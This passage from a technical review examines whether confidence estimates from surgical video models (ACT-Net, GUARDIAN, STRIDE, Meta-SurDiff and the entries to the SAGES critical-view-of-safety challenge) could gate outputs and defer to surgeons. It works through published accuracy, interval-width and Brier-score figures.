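where y₀ is the correct list, ε is random noise, f(x) is the first stage's guess for the video frames x, and ᾱₜ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as the steps go on. Early on, yₜ is nearly the correct list. By the last step it is little more than noise added to the first guess. With new footage nobody knows the correct list, so the model begins at the noisy end and works backwards, using the frames and the first guess to steer. Each run begins with different noise and therefore ends with slightly different numbers.

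Hao and colleagues turn this variation into a confidence estimate. They run the model many times on the same action and measure the interval width, which is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. With 200 runs, this is the range left after dropping the five lowest and five highest values. If the remaining values for "chop lens nucleus" run from 0.96 to 0.98, the width is 0.02, which indicates high confidence. A range of 0.40 to 0.90 gives a width of 0.50, which indicates much lower confidence. A gate would defer to the surgeon when the interval is wide and otherwise pass the model's result.

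The method avoids training and storing several models, but it still needs repeated runs. Because the runs share one trained network and one initial prediction, they can all make the same mistake, just as separate models trained on the same footage can.

### Wider intervals on wrong answers

ACT-Net reached an average precision of 40.6 on the five test recordings. A detection counted only if it named the action correctly and its box overlapped the labelled box enough. Without the diffusion stage the score was 39.3, and the best competing method scored 38.9. Requiring a closer overlap lowered ACT-Net's score only slightly, from 41.5 at the loosest setting to 39.7 at the strictest, so most of the errors were probably in naming the action rather than locating it.

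For eight of the 49 actions, Hao and colleagues report the mean interval width separately for correct and wrong answers. The widths here are multiplied by 100, as in the paper:

| Action | Labelled instances | Correct | Mean width when correct | Mean width when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp conjunctiva | 487 | 70% | 0.91 | 9.78 |
| Aspirate lens cortex | 168 | 61% | 1.37 | 15.82 |
| Chop lens nucleus | 652 | 61% | 0.54 | 9.73 |
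| Polish intraocular lens | 222 | 57% | 0.90 | 8.48 |
| Aspirate lens nucleus | 621 | 55% | 0.76 | 10.30 |
| Inject viscoelastic | 112 | 54% | 2.17 | 9.14 |
| Remove lens cortex | 174 | 47% | 0.42 | 5.84 |
| Forceps, no action | 280 | 46% | 2.67 | 8.38 |

Pooling the eight rows gives a mean width of about 1.0 for correct answers and 9.6 for wrong ones. For every action, the mean is 3 to 18 times larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. The largest mean for correct answers (2.67) is below the smallest mean for wrong ones (5.84), which suggests that one threshold might work for all eight actions.

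This is encouraging, but mean widths don't show how many errors a gate would catch. If every wrong answer had a width near 9.6, a threshold of 5 would catch nearly all of them. But the mean would also be 9.6 if nine in ten wrong answers had a width of 0.5 and the tenth had a width of 91.5. The gate would then catch only one error in ten, because the others would look as confident as a typical correct answer. This second pattern is plausible. When a few runs switch from one action to another, the values jump between roughly 0 and 1 and the interval becomes very wide, but when all the runs agree on the same wrong answer, it stays narrow.

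The comparison also makes the model look better than it would in real use, because Hao and colleagues took the best prediction for each labelled action, which requires knowing the label. A working system would also produce boxes where no labelled action was taking place. The 2,716 instances in the table come from only five operations, so the findings about widths may not hold for other patients or surgeons.

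Hao and colleagues presented confidence as a way to earn clinicians' trust. They set no threshold and withheld no outputs, so ACT-Net has no measured coverage or selective risk. The table gives a rough idea of how much a gate would need to defer, since 1,132 of the 2,716 answers (42%) were wrong. For example, a gate that deferred 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would defer 43% of all answers, and 7% of those it passed would still be wrong.

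Researchers soon applied diffusion models to other surgical tasks. *Surgical Triplet Recognition via Diffusion Model* (2024) used one to better link instruments, verbs and targets, and Meta-SurDiff later used diffusion sampling to recognise the phases of an operation.

### GUARDIAN: uncertainty and altered images

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a recognition model mislabel it, even though a person would see nothing unusual. *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* (2022), which describes itself as the first study of why triplet models fail, tested leading models under weak and strong versions of such changes. The danger for a gate is that an altered image may get both a wrong label and a high confidence score.

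Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) combined defences against altered images with an estimate of uncertainty in *GUARDIAN*. They used Rendezvous, an established triplet model, on CholecT45, a public set of videos of 45 gallbladder removals. They describe three steps in their code. First, they generate altered training images, choosing changes that increase the model's error. Next, they train on these images to make instrument detection more robust, and then do the same for triplet recognition. Finally, they apply conformal prediction to the trained model to assess how reliable its predictions are.

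Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer uses labelled images that the model did not train on to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. A clear image might yield only "hook, dissect, gallbladder", while a smoky one might yield four candidates. A gate could accept the first and defer to the surgeon on the second. The 90% figure holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones. Deliberately altered images do not meet this condition unless the developer includes similar alterations in the labelled set.

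Khan and colleagues report that the framework raised triplet performance from 8% to 23.58%, apparently on altered images. These figures are probably average precision, because their code uses the standard software for computing it on triplets. The defended model still scored below the undefended Rendezvous model, which reaches about 29% on unaltered images from the same collection.

Khan and colleagues highlight results on accuracy and resistance to attack. Their abstract and code description give no confidence figures for correct and wrong outputs and no rule for withholding an output. GUARDIAN therefore adds an idea to the case for a gate but little evidence. Resistance to deliberate alterations also does not show that uncertainty rises with the common causes of error in an operating room, such as smoke, blood and tissue hidden behind an instrument.

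### Triplet recognition in 2026

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2026) presents STRIDE, which can be added to a trained model. STRIDE averages the model's internal features and class scores over windows of 2, 8 and 32 seconds, then combines these averages with the current frame in a linear formula. If smoke or an instrument briefly hides the tissue, earlier frames can still contribute to the prediction. STRIDE improved full-triplet average precision in 24 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 7.4 points.

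In *Optimize Surgical Triplet Recognition*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach with MoeCo, a mixture-of-experts model that draws on several specialised parts, or experts, as needed. The experts hold descriptions of instrument tips, wrists and shafts. A general-purpose AI model generated these descriptions from pictures, and three researchers then pruned them. For example, a forked tip suggests a clipper, which cannot suck up fluid.

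| System | Frames it can use | CholecT45 | CholecT50 | ProstaTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous, the base of GUARDIAN | Current | 29.4 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| SPIRIT-TS | Current and past | 42.4 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| MoeCo | Whole recording | 42.6 | 40.5 | – |
| STRIDE with a large video model | Past and future | 45.1 | 43.0 | 44.6 |

ProstaTD contains 21 robot-assisted prostate removals from three centres. The SPIRIT-TS scores come from Abdi and colleagues, who rebuilt the system from its published description. MoeCo's CholecT50 result uses a different split of the videos from the other results, so a gap of a point or two in that column means little. Abdi and colleagues also obtained 50.7 on CholecT45 with another video model, but they excluded that result from their comparisons because the model's developers had trained it on data that included test videos.

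A system that must respond during an operation cannot use future frames, so the best scores here for live use are about 41 to 43. The general-purpose and medical models that Zhang and colleagues benchmarked are much further behind. None reached 5% on whole triplets, where random guessing scored 1.6%. The benchmark used macro-F1, which balances missed actions against false detections and gives every triplet equal weight.

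### One wrong part, one wrong triplet

A triplet is correct only if its instrument, verb and target are all correct. If a model named the instrument correctly 95% of the time, the verb 80% and the target 70%, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole triplet right only 53% of the time. Real errors often coincide, so the actual figure would differ, but it could not exceed the 70% for the target.

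Models recognise the target less accurately than the instrument or verb. In the best STRIDE result on CholecT45, average precision was 93.2 for instruments, 75.1 for verbs and 54.0 for targets. Metal instruments look distinctive, but they often partly cover the tissue they are working on. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues give the example of a grasper pulling back the gallbladder in one frame and the gut in another. The model must learn to treat the two frames as alike when recognising the instrument and verb, but as different when recognising the target.

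The model can even identify every instrument, verb and target correctly but combine them into the wrong triplets. For example, if a grasper is retracting the gallbladder while a hook dissects the cystic duct, the model might recognise all of these parts but report that the hook is dissecting the gallbladder. *TRCoRSurg* proposes measuring how often a model pairs the parts wrongly in frames where it has identified them all correctly. Its system reduced a broader rate of inconsistent triplets, which includes these mispairings, by more than 36% on CholecT45 relative to earlier work. Such errors are a particular problem for a gate if the confidence score comes from the separate parts, because a high score is justified for each part.

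### Rare triplets

In CholecT45, the most common triplet has over 40,000 examples and the rarest has eight. During training, almost every frame is therefore a negative example for the rarest triplet. A model that scored it near zero in all 90,500 frames would be wrong in only eight. When the rare action occurs, the model will tend to score it low and may give a high score to a similar-looking common action. A gate would then withhold the correct label and pass the wrong one.

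MoeCo is meant to counter this by randomly weakening two training signals during training, the signal that a rare triplet is absent from a frame showing a common one and the reward for recognising common triplets. Used alone, the method raised average precision on one validation set from 38.3 to 40.4. Rare triplets remain hard to recognise, however. Abdi and colleagues divided triplets into three equal groups by frequency and averaged the results over live models and all three datasets. With STRIDE, the rarest group scored 23.7 and the most common 53.9. Both had gained about three points, so the gap barely changed.

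Scarcity alone does not explain why rare triplets are hard to recognise. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, trained a model to name one of ten basic actions in short clips that people had already cut from longer recordings. The model found 92% of the true examples on average. Packaging, in which the surgeon puts tissue into a bag, had the fewest clips (149 of 11,915), but the model still found 96% of them. A bag is easy to recognise, while a rare triplet may differ from a common one only in a half-hidden piece of tissue.

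Xu and colleagues' task is also much easier, because the model does not have to find when an action begins, name its target or tell apart two actions happening at once. Even so, the share of true examples it found dropped to about 82% on lung and liver operations, which were not in the training data.

### How often a gate would have to defer

To compute average precision for one triplet, researchers sort the frames by score. At each frame that shows the triplet, they calculate the share of correct frames from the top of the list down to that point, and then they average those shares. If the only two true examples rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75. Each share is one minus the selective risk of a gate with its threshold at that frame. An average precision of 45 therefore corresponds to a selective risk of 55%, averaged over those thresholds and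 then over videos and triplets. It does not mean that 45% of outputs are correct.

Average precision includes very lenient thresholds that nobody would use, so a strict gate could do much better. Whether it does depends on where the errors fall. For example, two models could both have an average precision of about 50. If one ranked half of the true examples above every false one and the rest far down the list, a gate could pass that half without error. If the other had one false example for every true one throughout its ranking, about half the examples a gate passed would be false at any threshold.

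Abdi and colleagues set fairly strict thresholds for seven live models, so that each recovered half of the true labels in CholecT50. The models averaged 0.98 false alarms per second without STRIDE and 0.58 with it. The videos show about 1.5 actions at a time, so recovering half of them gives roughly 0.75 correct labels per second. If each false alarm is one wrong label in one frame, 44% of the labels shown (0.58 of every 1.33) would be wrong with STRIDE, compared with 57% without it.

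At those rates, a display would show about 68 correct labels and 52 false ones during the 90 seconds before the first clip, and leave out another 68 correct ones. The best current model would do better than this average of seven models, but Abdi and colleagues set the thresholds using the test labels, which a hospital would not have for new operations. Reducing selective risk to 10% would require a much stricter threshold, so a gate on full triplets would probably have to withhold well over half of the actions, and a larger share of the rare ones.

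The system would defer too often to prompt the surgeon each time. Showing no label would be less disruptive, but a triplet model already shows none for any action it scores below the threshold, so the surgeon could not tell whether the model had withheld a label or missed the action. Delay is also a problem for brief actions. With STRIDE, the model raised fewer false alarms but took an average of 9.3 seconds to recognise an action instead of 6.4, by which time a surgeon may already have closed a clip.

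Full triplets are therefore better suited to searching and reviewing recordings, where delay does no harm. Most of the uncertainty is about the target, which is a reason to withhold only the target, as Xue and colleagues do.

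## Recognising the phase of an operation: Meta-SurDiff

Naming the phase of an operation is easier than naming each action, because every frame belongs to exactly one of a few phases and the phases mostly follow a set order. The best models label more than 90% of frames of gallbladder surgery correctly, so a gate has far fewer errors to catch than it would with action triplets. *Meta-SurDiff* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase recognition system with two measures of its own uncertainty and proposes using them to decide which frames to refer to experts. The paper does not test this with experts, but it reports enough figures to estimate how well it would work.

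### One hundred predictions per frame

Meta-SurDiff uses the same kind of diffusion model as ACT-Net. An image network processes each frame, and a second network combines the result with information from earlier frames to give an initial probability for each of the seven phases in Cholec80. The diffusion model then revises these probabilities in 100 steps. Meta-SurDiff uses no future frames, so it could run during an operation.

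For each frame, Li and colleagues repeat the diffusion stage 100 times with different noise. This produces a table with 100 rows, one per run, and seven columns, one per phase. The system outputs the phase that most often scores highest across the runs, and the table also provides two signals of confidence.

The first signal is the interval width, calculated as in ACT-Net but separately for each phase.

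The second is a paired t-test between the two leading phases. For each run, the test takes the difference between their probabilities, and then it calculates

T = d̄ / (s / √N)

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of runs. With 100 runs, a T above about 1.98 is significant at the usual 5% level. If T is lower, the test treats the two phases as too close to call and flags the frame.

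Speed could be a problem in live use. One prediction takes 76 milliseconds, so 100 predictions in sequence would take more than seven seconds, while a new frame arrives every second. A computer could make many predictions in parallel because the diffusion stage is small. Cutting the number of diffusion steps from 100 to 10 also reduces the time per prediction to 9 milliseconds and lowers accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.0%.

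Both accuracies come from lenient scoring, which counts the neighbouring phase as correct within 10 seconds of a transition. Under strict scoring, Meta-SurDiff reaches 94.2%.

### What the two signals show on Cholec80

Li and colleagues tested the signals on 40 gallbladder removals. The mean interval width, multiplied by 100, was 0.65 for correct predictions and 13.40 for incorrect ones. The system had correctly labelled 50.8% of the 134 frames that the t-test flagged, compared with 91.2% of the rest, so a flagged frame was over five times as likely to be mislabelled as an unflagged one. Both signals were therefore associated with errors.

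The same table gives an overall accuracy of 81.3%. This is the plain average of the accuracies for the seven phases, so a short phase counts as much as a long one, while the 91.2% counts every frame equally. The ten-point gap between the two figures is therefore not the gain in accuracy from removing the flagged frames.

The table also fits poorly with the paper's main results, where the system finds an average of 90.0% of each phase's frames under strict scoring, well above 81.3%. The uncertainty figures may come from a weaker run of the model.

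### How many errors 134 flagged frames contain

Of the 134 flagged frames, 68 were correct and 66 were wrong. Calculating what share of all errors those 66 represent requires the size of the test set, which depends on the frame rate. The paper's Appendix A gives the rate as one frame per second. Appendix C describes calculating the two signals for every item in the test set and mentions no smaller sample.

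At that rate, Cholec80 has 184,578 frames, according to *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026). About 86,000 of them are in the first 40 recordings, according to *EndoNet* (2016), which introduced the collection. If Li and colleagues tested on the other 40, as is usual, they had about 98,600 test frames. An error rate of 8.8% among the unflagged frames gives about 8,700 errors. The t-test therefore caught 66 of roughly 8,700 errors, or about 0.8%.

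The conclusion holds unless this estimate is very far off. At the paper's best accuracy of 95.3%, there would be about 4,600 errors, and the t-test would have caught 1.4% of them. The 66 errors it caught would be half of the total only if the test set contained no more than about 900 frames, or 15 minutes of video. If the test had used all 25 frames the camera records each second, the share caught would be even smaller.

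Used as a gate, the t-test has 99.9% coverage but lowers the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It would refer only three or four frames per operation to an expert, and about 99% of the errors would still reach the surgeon.

The test flags so few frames because it checks only whether the leading phase's average probability is reliably above the runner-up's. Suppose 60 runs put all their probability on one phase and 40 put all theirs on another. The mean difference is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so T is 2.03. The frame passes, even though 40% of the runs gave a different answer. The test would flag only a split of 59 to 41 or closer. Extra runs make the test easier to pass, because the average becomes more precise. With 1,000 runs, a split of 540 to 460 would pass.

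Li and colleagues took both signals from *CARD* (2022), which tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The t-test was not much more useful there. It flagged 63 of the 10,000 test images. The model had misclassified 36 of those, which is 4% of its roughly 900 errors.

The same 100 runs could support a stricter rule, such as deferring to the surgeon whenever fewer than 95 runs agree. Li and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so their paper doesn't show how many errors a stricter rule would catch or how many correct labels it would withhold.

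### Widths for a phase that nobody knows yet

The interval width might make a better gate than the t-test. A gate that withheld labels with a width of 0.10 or more (10 on the scale used above) would withhold at most 6.5% of correct labels, because their mean width is only 0.0065. As with ACT-Net, the mean for wrong predictions is much less informative. With a mean of 0.134, the gate could catch anywhere from 4% to 100% of errors.

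A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues calculated the mean widths for the true phase of each frame, which they knew from the labels. During surgery, only the system's chosen phase is available. If that choice is wrong, the chosen and true phases can have different widths.

Suppose the surgeon is clipping the duct, but the runs swing between the two dissection phases and give clipping almost no probability. The width is then close to zero for clipping and large for the displayed phase, so a live gate would catch the error, although it would count as a confident error in the published figure. The opposite happens if every run gives the displayed phase a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 moves between clipping and a third phase. The width is then large for clipping but zero for the displayed phase, so the error would look easy to catch in the published figure, but a live gate would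 miss it.

When only two phases are plausible, one probability falls by about as much as the other rises. The widths are then nearly equal, so the published figures may be roughly right for many frames. Recalculating them for the chosen phase would show whether they are, and would need no new recordings.

### Confident errors during preparation

The results also differ widely between phases, which the averages don't show. The table below combines the published results with an estimate of the number of wrong frames in each phase. The estimate assumes that the 40 test operations had the average phase lengths given in *EndoNet*. The estimates add up to about 8,800 wrong frames, close to the 8,700 calculated above.

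| Phase | Accuracy | Mean width when correct | Mean width when wrong | Wrong frames (estimate) | Wrong frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 39.0% | 0.43 | 1.45 | 3,050 | 4 |
| Dissection of Calot's triangle | 97.4% | 0.13 | 10.69 | 990 | 4 |
| Clipping and cutting | 83.4% | 0.51 | 8.12 | 1,120 | 5 |
| Dissection of the gallbladder | 96.5% | 0.39 | 17.10 | 1,200 | 10 |
| Packaging | 88.8% | 0.97 | 27.31 | 440 | 4 |
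| Cleaning and coagulation | 78.9% | 3.07 | 23.99 | 1,500 | 27 |
| Retraction of the gallbladder | 84.6% | 3.24 | 45.89 | 510 | 12 |

Preparation (phase 0) lasts about two minutes and makes up 5% of the footage, but it accounts for about a third of the errors. The system labels 61% of preparation frames wrongly, and the mean width for those wrongly labelled frames is only 1.45. At most 15% of them can have a width of 10 or more, because a larger share would make the mean higher. In most of these errors, then, the 100 runs agree closely on how unlikely preparation is. The model's output could still be uncertain between two other phases, but the t-test checks for this by comparing the leading phases, and it flagged only five of about 5,000 preparation frames.

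No single threshold on the width would solve this. A threshold low enough to catch a typical error in preparation would also withhold a typical correct label in cleaning or retraction, where the mean widths for correct predictions are above 3. In ACT-Net, by contrast, the mean was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones across all the reported actions. Separate thresholds for each phase may not help much either, because the model labels the misclassified preparation frames as other phases.

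In the preparation phase, the model's low accuracy and narrow intervals suggest that it is often wrong and that its signals do not show this. Li and colleagues instead conclude that uncertainty is especially high in this phase, but by their own measure a narrow interval indicates confidence.

Mislabelling preparation is unlikely to hurt a patient, since the surgeon is still far from clipping. Errors during clipping and cutting matter more, and the t-test flagged about five of 1,100. The widths for clipping and cutting look more promising, at 0.51 for correct predictions and 8.12 for wrong ones, if the difference also appears for the phase the system predicts.

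### Phase recognition at another hospital

All the recordings in Cholec80 come from one hospital, so even a good threshold would have been tested only on that hospital's cameras and habits. In *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on robot-assisted prostate removals in Milan and Beijing. The models labelled 87% and 89% of frames correctly on new recordings from their own hospitals, but only 72% and 63% on nine recordings from London. A model trained in London reached 93% on the same nine recordings.

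Part of the difference comes from how surgeons work. In 27 of 35 Beijing recordings, the surgeons dissected the tip of the prostate before they cut the front of the bladder neck, which the London surgeons never did. When London surgeons were cutting the front of the bladder neck, the Beijing model labelled 73% of the frames as an earlier step, freeing the bladder.

Liu, Shi and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of the Milan and Beijing models, much as an ensemble does. Accuracy rose to 75%, but the combined models recognised only 26% of frames from the dissection behind the bladder neck, compared with 49% for the Milan model alone. The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so it is unknown whether the models' confidence dropped in London. If it did not, a confidence gate set in Milan or Beijing would pass most of the additional errors.

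### Switching to another model instead of a person

Some developers respond to low confidence by using another model, or another part of the same one, without ever involving a person. The system then always gives an answer and takes none of the surgeon's time, but every remaining error appears on the screen.

*Surgical Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Li, Shenoy and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for Cholec80. Its main model distinguishes all seven phases, and six smaller models each distinguish only one phase from the next. If the main model's confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts its label. Otherwise, the system uses the label from the smaller model that distinguishes the last reported phase from the one after it.

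Five of the six specialists were 93% to 98% accurate on their own pair of phases, compared with 87.44% for the main model on all seven. But a specialist can be right only if the true phase is one of its two options. If the last reported phase was wrong, the system may pick the wrong specialist, and that specialist's answer then determines which one is picked next. With specialists alone, long chains of these errors reduced accuracy to 86.92%.

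Switching by confidence gave 88.02% accuracy when the researchers first recalibrated the main model with temperature scaling. This was 0.58 percentage points higher than the main model's accuracy, or about one fewer error for every 22 the main model made. Without temperature scaling, accuracy fell to 65.64%.

Overconfidence alone cannot explain that collapse, although Li, Shenoy and colleagues blame it. An overconfident model's scores rarely fall below the threshold, so the system would nearly always keep the main model's label and be about as accurate as that model. For accuracy to drop by 22 points, the system must have sent at least 22% of the frames to specialists that got them wrong. A badly placed threshold is a more likely cause. Temperature scaling barely changes how the frames rank by confidence, but it does change how many fall below a fixed threshold.

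Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DSTED*, switch more gradually, between pathways inside one model. One pathway draws on the past minute of video and keeps only the moments that seem reliable. The other compares the current frame with difficult examples saved from training. The weight of each pathway is

g = σ(a · (τ − c))

where c is the model's highest phase probability, τ is a threshold, a sets how sharply the weight changes, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.7 and a = 10, for example, a frame with a confidence of 0.95 gives the pathway a weight of 0.08, and a frame with a confidence of 0.50 gives it 0.88. The extra information therefore matters mainly when the model is unsure.

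On AutoLaparo, a set of 21 recordings of hysterectomies (removals of the uterus), accuracy rose from 79.61% to 84.36%. The pathways alone raised it to 83.27%, and the confidence weighting added the other 1.09 points. In the journal version, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report that jitter, the flickering of the label between neighbouring frames, fell from 15.64% to 4.06%.

Confidence can also control when the label changes. In *Stabilizing Temporal Inference Dynamics for Online Surgical Phase Recognition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the current phase on the screen until enough evidence for another has built up. At each frame, their method divides the rival phase's probability by the current phase's and adds the natural logarithm of the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. If the rival has a probability of 0.6 and the current phase 0.3, the total rises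 by 0.69, and if the probabilities are reversed, it falls by up to the same amount. The label changes when the total, adjusted for how much the evidence varies, passes a threshold.

With one model on Cholec80, this raised accuracy only from 91.91% to 92.21%, but it cut a measure of fragmented, inconsistent labelling from 4.59 to 0.78. A threshold set too high can delay a real change of phase or miss it. Steadier labels also make it harder for a surgeon to decide whether to trust them. Flickering is a sign that the model is unsure, and a smoothed display removes that sign even when the label is wrong, unless it shows the model's confidence separately.

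## Judging the critical view of safety: the SAGES challenge

Reviewers can usually agree on which phase an operation is in, but surgeons who watch the same recording often disagree about whether the operating surgeon has cleared enough tissue to clip safely. A model's confidence can therefore be low either because it interprets the image poorly or because experts would disagree about the image. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) ran a competition that used the largest set of recordings yet labelled for this task and ranked models separately on accuracy and uncertainty.

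### The recordings and the contests

Alapatt and colleagues collected 1,000 recordings of gallbladder removal from 54 institutions in 24 countries. They cut each recording to the 90 seconds before the surgeon clipped the cystic duct or artery. Three annotators per clip judged whether the dissection met each of the three conditions at one frame every five seconds. Each annotator also gave a single confidence value between 0 and 1 for the whole clip.

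The organisers first contacted 106 people and drew the annotators from the 20 who remained. To qualify, candidates practised on 60 videos until they reached 70% agreement with reference labels. The published paper calls the annotators expert surgeons, but the 2024 design document by Alapatt and colleagues says they were all surgical residents.

Thirteen teams trained models on 700 of the clips. Each team submitted one program, and the organisers ran it on the other 300 clips. As in a live operation, the program could use only the current frame and earlier ones. For each frame it gave three probabilities, one per condition, which the organisers scored in three contests:

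- accuracy, by average precision against the annotators' majority vote;
- uncertainty, by Brier score against a target that includes the annotators' stated confidence;
- robustness, by average precision on ten subsets of the test clips, such as robotic operations or a particular make of camera, with the second-worst subset deciding the score.

The conditions were often visible only briefly. The majority of annotators saw two and only two tubular structures at some point in 413 of the 1,000 clips, but in only 12% of individual frames. This is an average of about five of the 18 labelled frames, or 26 seconds, in each of those clips. The majority saw a cleared hepatocystic triangle in 24% of frames and a gallbladder freed from the liver bed in 14%.

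### How often the annotators split

Alapatt and colleagues compare the programs with an imaginary expert who sides with the minority whenever the three annotators disagree. This expert matches the majority only when the vote is unanimous, so the expert's accuracy shows how often the annotators split. They split on the two structures in 23% of test frames, on the triangle in 27%, on the liver bed in 18%, and on at least one of these conditions in 43%.

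The five most accurate programs all beat the imaginary expert by a wide margin, and Alapatt and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs are approaching expert level. But an expert who always dissents is very easy to beat. It is fairer to compare the programs with an annotator picked at random from the three, who agrees with the majority in two thirds of the split frames. That annotator would match the majority vote in 92%, 91% and 94% of frames for the three conditions. The program from Farm, a team at Stanford University that won the accuracy contest, matched it in 90%, 89% and 92%. So the claim holds up reasonably well, even though the comparison favors the annotator, whose own vote counts toward the majority.

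People still disagree when they judge a whole recording. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, reanalysed the SAGES training clips and counted 495 in which the majority did not consider the critical view complete. In 135 of them (27%), one of the three annotators thought it was complete. Grüter, Daams and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, had a surgeon and a resident each score 283 full-length videos from a Dutch hospital group. The two disagreed in 29% of videos about whether the view was satisfactory. The surgeon was more lenient in 52 of the 82 disputed videos, so it may matter whether the SAGES annotators were residents or experienced surgeons. Grüter and colleagues did not train their raters in the scoring tool, which probably added to the disagreement, but the SAGES annotators were trained and still often disagreed.

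Some of this uncertainty would remain no matter how good the model became. A gate that withheld output on every frame where the panel disagreed about any condition could show output on at most 57% of frames.

### A target that includes doubt

For the uncertainty contest, the organisers used the soft target introduced earlier, which is the mean of the three annotators' scores. A "met" vote scores 0.5 plus half the annotator's confidence, and a "not met" vote scores 0.5 minus half the annotator's confidence. If two annotators vote "met" with confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 and the third votes "not met" with 0.6, their scores are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.20, and the target is about 0.62. For the same frame, a majority vote would give a target of 1, and the share of "met" votes would give 0.67.

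The choice between these targets affects what calibration means. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of examples. They used temperature scaling to recalibrate a model on the majority labels. Its average calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against the opinions of individual annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label turns a 70–30 split into a plain yes, so fitting to it raises the model's confidence on the examples where people disagree.

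Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating to individual opinions. One randomly chosen opinion per example worked about as well as the full spread of opinions. A hospital that has several surgeons rate its recordings should therefore keep their separate votes. The problem may also have affected the SAGES entry from an Eindhoven team, which used temperature scaling and still came eighth on uncertainty. Alapatt and colleagues do not specify which labels the team used to fit the temperature.

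Unlike a spread of opinions, the SAGES target is not the probability of anything. If all three annotators vote "not met" with a confidence of 0.58, the average in the test clips, the target is 0.21, although none of them voted "met". A program that reproduced the targets perfectly would reach the 0.999 threshold from the earlier clipping example only if all three annotators voted "met" with an average confidence of at least 0.998. Nobody could therefore set a threshold for these scores directly from the harm from errors and pauses.

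Quite different votes can also produce the same target. Three "met" votes with a confidence of 0.23 each give 0.62, as does the two-to-one vote above. The three hesitant annotators may need a better view, which the operating surgeon could often provide. The annotators in the split vote are fairly sure but may have different standards, so a clearer image might not resolve their disagreement.

Each annotator gave one confidence value per clip, so the target changes from frame to frame only when a vote changes. If smoke hides the triangle for ten seconds but the votes stay the same, a program that becomes less confident during those seconds loses points.

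### The results

The table gives seven of the 14 sets of scores, with each team's rank in brackets. For the baseline, the organisers retrained an existing model on the SAGES clips. The model first locates the instruments and anatomy.

| Team | Average precision | Brier score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 69.09 (1) | 0.058 (9) | 57.71 (3) |
| Theator | 68.87 (2) | 0.022 (1) | 58.11 (2) |
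| SDS-HD | 68.80 (3) | 0.024 (3) | 59.06 (1) |
| Pandas | 61.50 (6) | 0.023 (2) | 51.66 (6) |
| Transformers | 20.03 (11) | 0.038 (5) | 18.01 (11) |
| CVS HUST | 16.01 (12) | 0.043 (6) | 11.65 (13) |
| Baseline | 59.05 | 0.124 | 50.62 |

The surgical video company Theator achieved the best Brier score, 0.022, which is 82% lower than the baseline's 0.124. The baseline is a weak comparison, though, because it did worse than a program that answered 0.5 for every frame would have. The target can differ from 0.5 by at most half the annotators' average confidence, which had a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.27 in the test clips. Such a program would therefore have scored no more than (0.58² + 0.27²)/4, or about 0.102.

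Ranks for accuracy and robustness correlate at 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much of this correlation comes from the design, since both contests used average precision on the same 300 clips. The test clips also differed fairly mildly from the training clips. They came from the same eight equipment makers, and at most one country in the test set was missing from the training set. The robustness contest did not score confidence, so it cannot show whether a program's confidence falls on unfamiliar footage.

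The teams' ranks for accuracy and uncertainty correlate at only 0.38. With 13 teams, two unrelated rankings could easily correlate that much by chance. Farm shows the clearest mismatch, ranking first on accuracy and ninth on uncertainty.

The two-structure condition, which most directly guards against clipping the wrong duct, was difficult even for the leading programs. The best average precision was 59 for this condition, compared with 85 for the cleared triangle, though part of the gap arises because annotators judged the triangle clear twice as often. Averaged over possible thresholds, the best program would be wrong in 41% of the frames in which it confirmed two structures.

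The results look better when measured by plain accuracy. SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) reports that the winner, Theator, reached about 96% concordance with the expert annotations. The figures in the paper are lower, at 90%, 88% and 92% for the separate conditions and 76% for all three in the same frame. If the test frames resembled the whole collection, a program that always answered "not met" would be right 88%, 76% and 86% of the time. Theator's program would then be only about two percentage points better on the first condition, the two structures.

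### A good Brier score without a useful gate

The Transformers team from University Hospital Cologne came fifth on uncertainty, and CVS HUST from Huazhong University came sixth, both well ahead of Farm. But their average precision was 20.03 and 16.01, respectively. Ranking the frames at random would give about 16.6, the average share of frames that met a condition. If a gate confirmed a condition whenever the score from Transformers was high enough, about 80% of its confirmations would be wrong, averaged over thresholds, compared with 31% using Farm's scores.

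A simplified example shows how a program can get a respectable Brier score without recognising anything. Suppose 16.6% of frames meet the condition, and the three annotators always agree and always state a confidence of 0.58. The target is then 0.79 for a frame that meets the condition and 0.21 for one that does not.

| Program | Output | Brier score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every frame | 0.31 | 0.047 | 16.6 |
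| Always right, fully certain | 1 or 0 | 0.044 | 100 |
| Always right, softened | 0.79 or 0.21 | 0 | 100 |

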